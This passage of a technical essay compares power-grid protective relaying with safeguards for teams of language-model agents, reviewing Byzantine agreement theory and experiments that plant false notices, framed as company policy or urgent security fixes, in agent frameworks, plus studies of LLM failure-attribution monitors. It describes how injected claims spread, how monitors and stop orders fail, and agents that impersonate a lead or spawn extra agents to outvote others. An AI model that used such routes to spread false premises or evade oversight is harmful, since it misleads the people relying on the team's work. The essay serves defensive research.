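The error can still reach every agent before it dies out. With the same probabilities, an agent passes the error on before dropping it 93% of the time, so the error reaches the fifth agent with a probability of at least 75%. Removing loops gives the safeguards a fixed order, as on a radial feeder, but it doesn't protect the agents below the fault. Customers below an open breaker only wait for their supply to return, while agents below a faulty agent keep working from a false premise.

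The eigenvalue λ therefore indicates whether an error persists, but gives little information about how far it travels. In another example from Chakrabarti and colleagues, a single node joins two tightly linked groups, and they ask which node to immunise. Choosing the node with the most links would mean immunising a member of one of the groups. Immunising the joining node is better, because it lowers λ by 0.0315, compared with 0.0153 for an ordinary member. But λ was 6.803 to begin with, so an error inside either group would still spread there almost as before. For selectivity, the more important gain is that the error can no longer cross to the other group.

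### When the evidence comes from the suspects

A relay measures current directly, but a safeguard among agents often has to rely on the agents' reports about each other, including reports from the faulty agent. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different recipients. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

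In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 did receive "retreat", he has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants disagree.

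Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two matching reports. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, agreement in the presence of f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 participants, so 4 for one traitor, 7 for two and 10 for three. Approximate agreement needs just as many.

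When participants cannot all reach one another directly, agreement also depends on the links between them. Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that the network must have a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, meaning that splitting it requires removing at least 2f + 1 nodes. Any two nodes then have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that share no intermediate node. If the sender sends a copy along each route, the f traitors can corrupt at most f copies, so the true copies outnumber the false ones. Agreement is possible only if both conditions hold, and together they are sufficient.

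This requirement conflicts with the first condition of relay grading, the single path. Removing one internal node splits a radial network. Dolev (1981) observes in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that in a tree almost any faulty processor can prevent agreement.

The need for many routes also makes it harder to stay below the epidemic threshold. A connectivity of 2f + 1 means that every node has at least 2f + 1 links, and λ is never smaller than the average number of links per node. A team that can outvote one liar therefore has a λ of at least 3, and one that can outvote two has a λ of at least 5. The conflict is weaker if votes and work travel over separate links, since an agent need not act on the contents of a vote.

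Signatures relax the first bound. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. In the three-general case, a commander who sends conflicting orders has signed both, and the lieutenants discover this when they compare them. The requirement on the links also drops to a minimum, since the loyal generals only need to be connected by routes that avoid traitors.

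Software agents can sign messages with little computation, but a signature proves who sent a message, not that its content is true. Lamport and colleagues make a similar point about a faulty sensor. Their method ensures that every processor uses the same reading, but that reading may still be meaningless. An agent that has picked up a false claim from a web page will sign it and send the same version to everyone. Because these messages agree, comparing them won't expose the agent.

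Agreement also takes time. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, by Dolev and Strong, proves that no method can tolerate f faults in fewer than f + 1 rounds of messages, with or without signatures. Guarding against one lying agent therefore takes at least two rounds, and by then four of the five agents in the illustrative team hold the error.

These methods also do not identify the faulty component. Dolev describes a processor that receives a message from z and learns that all the others received something different. It cannot conclude that z is faulty, because it and z might be the only two reliable processors. Assuming a limit on the number of faults sometimes makes it possible to identify the faulty processors, but in many cases they remain indistinguishable from the others. Agreement lets a system keep working despite a faulty component, without disconnecting anything,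 but a selective trip requires the harder step of identifying which component to disconnect.

### Which tasks keep a malicious node's effect local

Nesterenko and Arora (2002), in *Tolerance to Unbounded Byzantine Faults*, asked whether the damage from a malicious node can stay near its source even if nobody identifies the node and it never stops misbehaving. Dubois, Masuzawa and Tixeuil (2010), in *Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization*, defined the containment radius. A system has containment radius c if, after it settles, every correct node more than c links from any malicious node works properly and never has to change its output again.

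Confinement is possible only for tasks that each node can check from the states of nearby nodes. One example is colouring, in which every node must have a different colour from its neighbours. A malicious node can keep changing colour and force its neighbours to react, but its colour doesn't constrain nodes further away, and known protocols achieve a radius of one. Another example, with a radius of two, is the "dining philosophers" problem, in which neighbours share a tool that only one of them can use at a time.

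The result fails for tasks in which a node's correct answer depends on something far away. If the states of two nodes r links apart constrain each other, the containment radius is at least r. The standard example is building a tree, where every node must choose one neighbour as its parent so that following the parents from any node leads to a single root. A malicious node can claim to be the root. Its neighbours cannot detect the false claim, so they adopt it as their parent, and their own neighbours follow. Dubois and colleagues show that the reach of even one malicious node's effect can grow in proportion to the size of the network.

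One of the weaker guarantees they found limits how often malicious nodes can disturb the others instead of how far the disturbance reaches. Their protocol for building a tree allows at most f × Δ^d disturbances, where f is the number of malicious nodes, Δ is the largest number of links at any node and d is the greatest distance between correct nodes. With one malicious node, three links per node and a distance of four, the limit is 81, after which the correct nodes stay undisturbed. The limit applies if the real root behaves correctly and the correct nodes remain connected. For the related task of agreeing on a direction for every link in an existing tree, even this weaker guarantee fails once there are two malicious nodes.

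Their second approach, in *The Impact of Topology on Byzantine Containment in Stabilization* (2010), replaces the radius with an area that depends on where the malicious nodes are. When nodes look for the shortest route to the root, the area consists of the nodes at least as close to an impostor as to the real root. On a line with the root at one end, an impostor at the other and five correct nodes between them, the impostor can capture the three nearest to it but not the other two. Dubois and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee a smaller area.

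Agent teams do both local and global work. The rule that two agents must not edit the same file at once is local, and so is the requirement that each function pass its own tests. A violation of either can be confined to nearby agents. A shared plan is global, because an agent ten steps downstream may do its part perfectly and still be wrong if the plan rests on a false premise. Authority is also global. If agents take instructions from a lead agent, which takes them from a person, the chain of command is a tree, and an agent that falsely presents itself as the lead corresponds to the impostor.

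That case may be easier than the theory suggests. The nodes in these proofs are anonymous, but agents can carry credentials that others can verify, so an impostor without the real root's credential could not pass for the root. Credentials don't stop a false premise, because the agent spreading it may have all the right ones.

### Whether a safeguard can outrun the fault

Control engineers have studied confinement in systems whose parts affect each other physically. Wang, Matni and Doyle (2014), in *Localized LQR Optimal Control*, consider a network in which each part has its own controller. In every step the state of the system changes according to

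x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k] + w[k]

where x is the state of all the parts at step k, A describes how the parts influence each other, u is the controllers' actions, B describes the effect of those actions, and w is any outside disturbance. They look for controllers that keep a disturbance within d links of where it struck and remove it completely within T steps.

Each controller compares the actual state of its part of the network with the state it predicted, and broadcasts the difference, which is the disturbance, to the controllers around it. The controllers at the edge of the region then choose their actions so that B u exactly cancels the influence A x would carry across, and the parts beyond the edge never change. Only controllers within d + 1 links of the disturbance have to act, and each needs a model of only its own neighbourhood. If part of the network changes, engineers only have to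 recalculate for the parts nearby.

An edge controller can cancel a disturbance only if it learns of the disturbance before it arrives. According to *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis* (2016), a message must therefore reach a neighbouring controller in less than one time step, the time a disturbance takes to cross one link. If messages are fast enough, confinement reduces performance very little. In an example in *Separable and Localized System Level Synthesis for Large-Scale Systems* (2017), messages travel twice as fast as the disturbance. The localised controllers hold the disturbance within two links and perform less than 0.1% worse than conventional designs, which let it affect the whole network.

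Protective relays can confine a fault without acting faster than its effects spread. A short circuit affects the current and voltage along the whole feeder almost instantly, long before any breaker can move. Grading works because equipment can survive a fault current for a second or so, and the healthy sections return to normal as soon as the current stops. Where the American Electric Power engineers needed a faster decision, they laid optical fibre, a channel separate from the lines that carried the fault.

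AI agents offer neither advantage by default. An agent that has acted on a false message does not return to normal when the sender stops, and a safeguard that works by sending messages to agents uses the same channel as the error. How far behind it falls depends on three times. Let the safeguard take D seconds to notice the fault, let an agent take h seconds to read a message, act on it and pass the error on, and let a stop order take m seconds to cross one link. If the order starts from the faulty agent and follows the error, it catches up after

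D / (h − m)

links. With a detection time of 60 seconds, 20 seconds per agent and 5 seconds per link for the order, it catches up after 4 links. If agents read the stop order in turn like any other message, m equals h and the order never catches up. In the fully linked team of five, every agent is one link from every other, so the safeguard would have to detect the fault and deliver the order within 20 seconds to save anyone.

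A platform that can halt every agent at once doesn't need to catch up with the error, but it loses all the healthy work unless it knows where the error has spread. Airlock's log of what each agent has read provides this information. Even so, at the same speeds, the error would already have spread three links by the time the fault was detected.

The alternative is to slow the error down. If the platform holds each message until a check has finished, no unchecked message reaches another agent, but this also delays every healthy message. Relay grading adds no delay in normal operation, because the waiting begins only when a fault occurs. Holding only messages that lead to hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments or deletions, would reduce the delay, but false premises could still spread through the rest.

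Cancellation carries over poorly to AI agents. In the control model, effects add up, so an equal and opposite action removes a disturbance completely. An agent that holds a false belief may ignore a correction or only partly accept it, and nobody has a model of A for a language model's beliefs. The speed condition still applies because it does not depend on effects adding up. Whatever the safeguard does at the edge of a zone, it must act before the error crosses.

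### What the theories assume about networks and faults

| Theory | What someone must know about the network | Limit on the number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic threshold | The value of λ, or an upper bound on it | None |
| Agreement | Who the members are | Fewer than a third of the members without signatures |
| Containment radius | Each node knows only its neighbours | None for local tasks |
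| Localised control | A model of the region around each part | None, because effects add up |

Some of this theory applies when the graph is unknown. Dolev's bounds hold even if no processor knows how the others are linked. For the epidemic threshold, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives an upper bound on λ, the largest number of links at any node. If a platform allows each agent at most three links, λ is therefore at most 3, whatever the graph looks like.

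Unannounced changes in membership and links are more serious. Dolev's processors must know the full list of members, because otherwise a faulty one could invent others to vote with it. An agent that can start other agents can do the same. Agents can also open unplanned channels, and each one may raise λ, exceed the cap on links and bring distant agents within a malicious agent's reach. These theories give a guarantee only if the platform enforces the graph, for example by refusing every message that does not travel over an approved link.

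A limit on the number of faults matters most for agreement, but the number of faulty agents is not fixed if the error spreads by persuasion. A team of five can outvote one agent that argues for a false claim, but the illustrative team has more than two such agents after one round. The agents therefore have to vote before they read each other's work, or the votes have to come from agents that never read it.

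The remaining assumption is that failures are independent. The proofs in agreement theory do not need it, since they allow any f members to fail together. But an engineer has to choose f, and usually justifies the choice by arguing that more than f simultaneous failures are unlikely. Suppose that each of seven agents has a 5% chance of accepting a certain false claim. Without signatures, seven members can tolerate two failures. If the agents fail independently, the chance that more than two accept the claim is about 0.4%. If all seven run on the same model and read the same misleading document, they may well fail together, and the chance is then close to 5%. With four agents, which can tolerate one failure, the chance of too many failures is 1.4% if they fail independently and still close to 5% if they fail together. Adding agents that fail together therefore does not reduce the risk.

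Clustered faults cause a similar problem in networks with few links. In *Consensus on an Unknown Torus with Dense Byzantine Faults*, Oglio, Hood and colleagues study a grid whose opposite edges join up. They point out that on such a network, the need for 2f + 1 separate routes means the faults must lie far apart. Their solution allows a whole column to be faulty, but only the columns without faults have to agree. This is close to what a protection engineer would do, since it gives up the affected section and guarantees the rest. But it relies on the faults staying in one column, and errors that pass between agents in ordinary messages need not do so.

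## Experiments on how errors spread through agent teams

The five-agent example used invented probabilities. Several research groups have planted errors in real teams of language-model agents, varied who talks to whom, and recorded how far the errors spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also fitted the epidemic model to their results in *From Spark to Fire*, so their teams can be compared directly with the threshold.

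### A false notice in six teams

Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim and count an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output logically implies the claim or if the agent's conclusion would no longer hold without it. For example, an agent that loads data from an outdated address has adopted the claim that the address is current, even if it never mentions the address. Repeating the claim in order to reject it does not count as adoption.

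The experiments used teams of three or four agents, including a reviewer, in six open-source frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT the agents form a chain, for example from product manager to architect to engineer to reviewer. In LangGraph and CrewAI they form a star, in which a supervisor hands out work and collects the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL they all read one shared conversation, so every agent is linked to every other.

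The researchers then added an outdated notice about a change of data source to the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached all the workers soon after the supervisor adopted it, and in the shared conversations it spread in at most three steps.

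The reviewers did not stop it, probably because the work they read already relied on the notice and nothing they saw contradicted it.

Placing the notice in an agent's standing instructions also gave it unusual authority. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task set and wording. A bare claim almost never reached the final output, except on mathematics problems in MetaGPT, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the claim was presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final output in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32 to 52% in CrewAI.

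Agents therefore judge what they read to some extent, unlike a cable carrying a fault current. This may be why *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents coped better with Byzantine members than teams of traditional agents did. But this judgment also makes β, the probability of passing an error on, depend on the wording, which an attacker can choose.

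### The fitted rates and the threshold

To estimate β and the probability δ of dropping an error, Xie and colleagues replaced the false notice with a meaningless random codeword. They gave it to one of five agents and ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. They counted an agent as reached once its output contained the exact codeword.

| Topology of five agents | λ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × λ | Final spread |
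|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with two-way links to the hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.47 | 82.3% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |

An error dies out if β × λ is smaller than δ. The fully linked team resembles the earlier example, which assumed values of 0.4 and 0.05. The team's ratio of β × λ to δ is 59, so a safeguard would have to stop about 98% of transmissions to bring it below the threshold. In the star, the fitted chance of dropping the codeword is zero, so any chance of passing it on keeps the team above the threshold.

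The codeword reached 92% of the one-way chain even though the chain is below the threshold, because at the fitted rates an agent is more than 99.9% likely to pass it on before dropping it.

Any return links that the random draw produced would raise λ, but the spread was smaller with them than without. With only 20 trials, this could be chance. Two trials in which the first handover failed would lower the average by eight points.

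The fitted values of δ are probably too low for real errors. Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless string, and once the codeword had reached every agent in a trial, the researchers assumed that all of them kept it until the end. Each pair of values was also fitted to only four points of an averaged curve.

Xie and colleagues repeated the fit on logs of their attack runs, which contain realistic false claims. The typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword. The threshold also ranks the frameworks in the wrong order. The LangChain and MetaGPT teams have a λ of 0, yet the false claim reached 96% and 94% of their final outputs. The CrewAI team has a ratio of about 19, and the claim reached 42%. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. On tasks that end after a few rounds, how readily each agent accepts a claim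 matters more.

### Where the error enters

In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, the researchers gave a false notice to either the supervisor or a worker. When the supervisor received it, it spread to the whole team in both frameworks. When a worker received it, the average spread was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because a worker's error can reach the other workers only if the supervisor adopts it.

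The worker figures may exaggerate the difference. One agent is a quarter of a four-agent team, so an average spread below 25% suggests that the worker itself often failed to adopt the notice. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls it, and in some runs the supervisor may never have done so.

The researchers also varied when someone intervened. An average of 1.0 rounds of work had been polluted before an intervention at step 2, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts only the work done before the intervention, so it would grow even if agents accepted every correction immediately. It therefore doesn't establish the growing resistance to correction that the researchers describe, but it shows how much work a backup would have to discard if it waited longer.

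### Blocking single claims

Xie and colleagues' safeguard checks every message between agents. A language model splits the message into individual claims, and a small classifier compares each one with a record of claims already confirmed. The safeguard accepts claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the contradicted claim and delivers the rest of the message.

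Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In the fastest mode, the safeguard forwards them with a warning. In the balanced mode, it checks those from agents that collect, summarise or decide. In the strict mode, it checks them all, using a language model and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

The protection zone here is a single claim rather than a whole agent, so the sender keeps working and the sound part of its message still arrives. The benefit is clearest in a comparison with two coarser methods, one that replaces whole messages it judges unsafe and one that rejects agent handovers that break routing rules.

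| Safeguard | Final output free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Replacing whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Rejecting handovers | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |

The coarser methods usually stopped the claim, but they also stopped the work, which a protection engineer would call a non-selective trip. Detection without blocking made almost no difference. When the researchers removed the blocking step from their strict mode, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% without any safeguard.

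Each mode averages at least 89%, but that average includes bare claims, which rarely spread anyway. Without them, the fastest mode averages 86%. Its weakest result was 58.3%, in LangGraph against claims presented as company policy. All three modes reached 76.7% in LangGraph against false security warnings. The averages also depend on the record and the knowledge base, and a team working on something new may have nothing reliable to check against. Xie and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

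A run without a safeguard used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. The three protection modes used roughly three to eight times as many tokens for each usable output and took 150 to 218 seconds.

The safeguard also did not bring the teams below the epidemic threshold. The researchers refitted the model with the safeguard on, using one star and one fully linked team of four agents. In the strict mode, β fell from 0.42 to 0.04 in the star and from 0.26 to 0.05 in the fully linked team, but β × λ was still larger than δ in both. At these rates the false claim would double its reach in about ten rounds in the star and five in the linked team, compared with fewer than one and a half without the safeguard. It reached only 4% of agents in the star and 8% in the linked team because the tasks ended first. The slower growth would give a backup several rounds to act, which it would not have in an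 unprotected team. In a team that runs for days, the claim would keep spreading unless someone removed it.

### Why the studies disagree about hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that hierarchical teams withstood a faulty agent best. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems of two to five agents, either by rewriting its role description or by inserting errors into its messages. The agents wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged answers. They ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score dropped by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear ones.

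In the hierarchical systems, the agent at the top receives several answers to the same question. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge can reject a faulty debater's answer in favour of the other's. The faulty agent was one of those doing the work, and the researchers did not report a test with a faulty judge. When they corrupted the agents that hand out tasks in two of the other systems, the scores on code were four to five points lower than with a faulty worker.

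Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the opposite. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks in five domains, they dropped, delayed or damaged messages between otherwise normal agents. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

Almost all of this gap came from losing the messages in which agents pass their evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. When those messages disappeared, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than sequential and hierarchical teams, because the deciding agent could usually get the evidence by another route. Sequential and hierarchical teams had only one path for the evidence, so a broken link cut off every agent below it, a problem utilities avoid by building loops. When messages with instructions or observations went missing,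 the topology made less than one point of difference.

A second path also explains a result in *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected 15 types of fault into three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and measured the share of normally solved tasks that each system still solved. When they removed essential information from the messages, MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, still solved more than 90% of these tasks, because its agents can look things up in a shared pool of messages. Camel, in which two agents pass information back and forth without such a pool, solved about 67%.

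MetaGPT did much worse with a faulty plan, keeping 44% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic, in which a judge agent sends faulty answers back for revision, kept more than 89%. Its return link carries the correction back, whereas a return link in the epidemic model can only spread an error further.

That protection disappeared when Jia and colleagues told the agents to trust each other's output without checking. MetaGPT then solved none of its usual tasks. Table-Critic kept 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, which the researchers attributed to GPT-5 following the corrupted instruction more strictly. Some of the difference between systems may come from their tasks, since one was tested on programming, one on questions about tables and one on online shopping. The reversal between the two models occurred on the same system, so it avoids this problem and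 suggests that a better model is not reliably a better safeguard.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents on the same computing budget, without planting errors. They ran 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report that errors grew 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator that checks the work.

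These figures use the amount of text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The independent agents never exchanged messages, and a program joined their answers without comparing them, so the 17.2 cannot measure errors passing from one agent to another. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

The results behind that average differ widely between tasks. On financial analysis, the failure rate was 65% for a single agent and 37% for a team with a coordinator. On a planning game, it was 43% for a single agent, 72% for a team with a coordinator, and 67% for agents that discussed the game without one. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to whether the work divides naturally into parts.

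The word "hierarchy" therefore covers several different experiments:

| Study | What went wrong | Result for teams with an agent at the centre or top |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A worker produced errors | Smallest loss of the three structures |
| Xie and colleagues | A worker received a false notice | Average spread of 10 to 16% |
| Xie and colleagues | The supervisor received a false notice | The whole team adopted it |
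| Zhou and colleagues | Messages disappeared or arrived damaged | Almost total failure, as in sequential teams |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes, none planted | Less extra work than with independent agents, mixed results on tasks |

A central agent helps if the fault is below it and it can compare several answers. It does harm if it is itself at fault or depends on a single message that never arrives.

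### Can a designer impose a radial network?

Designers can choose who reports to whom, so they can give a team the fixed order of a radial feeder, in which each branch has a backup closer to the root. In the star frameworks, the supervisor also kept most workers' errors from reaching the other workers, as selectivity requires.

But a supervisor's failure also reaches every agent. A feeder has the same weakness at the substation, so engineers protect the substation especially well. The safeguard's balanced mode applies the same idea by checking uncertain claims only when they come from influential agents. In LangGraph, it raised the share of clean outputs against claims presented as company policy from 58.3% to 85.8%, and the strict mode did no better. The balanced mode used almost as many tokens there as the strict mode, because most messages in a star pass through the supervisor. In the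 other topologies, it used fewer than half as many.

A team designed as a tree may not pass information along a tree. MetaGPT's agents work in sequence, but each can read everything the earlier ones produced, so later agents can still see an error that another agent has corrected. Limiting each agent to its immediate predecessor's output would restore the single path, but it would also remove the second source of evidence that kept Zhou and colleagues' flat teams working. This trade-off does not arise for relays on a feeder, because the power and the fault current need a common path but the relays need no evidence from each other.

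A fixed order of agents does not by itself confine errors, as the one-way chain showed. Similarly, any fault on a radial feeder without breakers would black out the whole feeder.

### What small teams cannot show

Xie and Huang planted errors in teams of at most five members. In a fully linked team, every agent is one link from every other, and in a star the greatest distance is two. These teams are too small to show whether an error fades with distance, as the surges of the 2003 blackout did, or whether it stays in one region of a large network.

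The fitted rates can't safely be extrapolated to larger populations either. If the value of 0.37 held in a fully linked population of fifty, the ratio would be 725 instead of 59. It probably would not hold, because an agent that reads 49 messages is unlikely to give each one as much weight as an agent that reads four. The share of messages a safeguard would have to stop could therefore be higher or lower than in the small team, and these experiments don't show which.

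Planting the errors also made their spread easier to analyse than it would be outside the laboratory. The researchers knew which claim was false, where it started and which agents could read it. Each team had fixed members working on the same task, and only one error passed through it at a time. On the open internet, agents belong to different owners, join and leave, and read the same popular pages and tools, which can act as unplanned hubs. Some of these differences might slow an error down. Agents with no common employer have less reason to believe a message about company policy, and in these experiments the bare claims mostly did not spread. But the experiments used short tasks with a single insertion, and a false claim on a widely read page would reach many agents at once and keep reaching new ones.

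## Experiments on finding and isolating a faulty agent

The researchers who planted those errors knew which agent was faulty, but a safeguard on a working team has to find the faulty agent before it can disconnect it. A relay does this within a fraction of a second, using only measurements at its own position. For agents, researchers have mostly tried asking a language model to read the team's log and name the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution.

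### Why messages carry no fault current

Comparing the current at the two ends of a line can reveal a fault because charge is conserved. An agent's output doesn't have to balance its input in the same way. An agent that summarises a 40-page report discards nearly everything it received, as its user wanted. An agent that adds up a column of figures sends out a number that appeared in none of its inputs. A monitor that counted the words or claims going into and out of either agent would find a large difference whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

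This also leaves a backup without the cue it would have on a feeder, where the current disappears. When a platform pauses an agent, no measurable quantity falls to zero. The false claim may already be in another agent's draft, and a wider safeguard would have to search for it before deciding whether to trip.

A false message also looks much like a true one. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted those tests as correct. The tests and the review agree with each other, so the mistake shows only when someone compares them with the earlier request.

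*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) calls this comparison a cross-step check. In one of its examples, an agent in a text game says that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step in the log shows that the book is not there. A monitor that read only the later message would miss the error.

Errors also change form as agents use them. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, describe a team of agents that had to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent failed to find the price, another assumed one, and the team based its final answer on that assumption. Because the team had converted the assumed price into an estimate of earnings, a search of the answer for the original figure might not find it.

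Rewording a faulty step usually doesn't stop a language model from finding it. Xu and Gao had one model paraphrase the faulty step in 285 logs and asked two others to find it again. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5, both within the margin of error. A monitor that interprets the meaning of messages can therefore handle rewording, but it has to read much more than the current message.

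Finding a faulty agent may also take time. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and that the consequences of a bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

### Naming the agent from a finished log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 logs of failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required web searches, files and calculations. In 126 of the logs, an algorithm had assembled the team for the question, and the run lasted at most ten steps, where a step is one agent's turn. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and run from 5 to 130 steps.

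The benchmark defines the cause of a failure by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the rest of the run follow from it. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake at step t is decisive. Several mistakes may pass this test, so the label goes to the earliest:

t* = min { t : the run failed, and would have succeeded if step t had been correct }

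The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs to apply this definition. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels until the group discussed them. This uncertainty limits how well any automatic method can do. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that several researchers argue that which single step was faulty is often the wrong question to ask.

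Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tested three methods, in which GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of agents and steps identified correctly when GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the team's question, which a safeguard on a working team would not have either.

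| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |

Averaged over all conditions, including those in which GPT-4o knew the right answer, reading the whole log identified the faulty agent most often (53.5%), and reading one step at a time identified the faulty step most often (14.2%). When GPT-4o did not know the right answer, all the methods found the step in short logs less often than random guessing would. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods almost never found the exact step in logs of more than 90 steps.

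Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test with recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
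| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages imply a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so each long log changes the long-log score by 3.6 points. Even so, the gain in finding the step is too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 now identifies the right agent in about two of three short logs and four of five long ones. The agent is probably easier to identify in the long logs because they all come from the same five agents, of which the web browser causes the most failures.

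Zheng and colleagues also studied smaller open models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score each step as faulty or not. On short logs, the probe found the faulty step 48% of the time from the activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 14% when they asked the same model directly. They conclude that models hold more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Part of the gain may come from the position of the faulty step, because a probe trained on labelled logs can learn where in a log mistakes tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in this kind of test.

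In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, one model makes an initial guess at the faulty agent and step. Three evaluators, which run on the same model with different instructions, then reread the log and give their own answers with a confidence score. The method selects the answers with the highest total confidence. The researchers use these results to fine-tune the original model, which then judges new logs alone.

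Across four models and two ways of presenting the log, AgentLocate identified the right agent in 38 to 69% of short logs (58% on average) and the right step in 17 to 38%. On long logs, it identified the right agent in 38 to 63%. It usually beat the methods Xia and colleagues compared it with, but on long logs GPT-4o did slightly better with a plain prompt (58%) than with AgentLocate (54%). The best results may be partly due to chance, because accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of evaluators. With a Qwen model and short logs, accuracy on the agent was 36% with one evaluator, 69% with three, 52% with five and 67% with seven.

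The agents that AgentLocate and the other methods most often misidentified as the cause of a failure were typically those that check results or fetch information late in a run. Earlier mistakes first become visible at these agents, so the judge attributes the failure to the agent where the symptom appears. Exempting these agents would not help, because they also cause many failures. On a feeder, by contrast, the relay that measures the fault current is on the path to the fault, so the symptom leads toward it.

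### What planted errors hide

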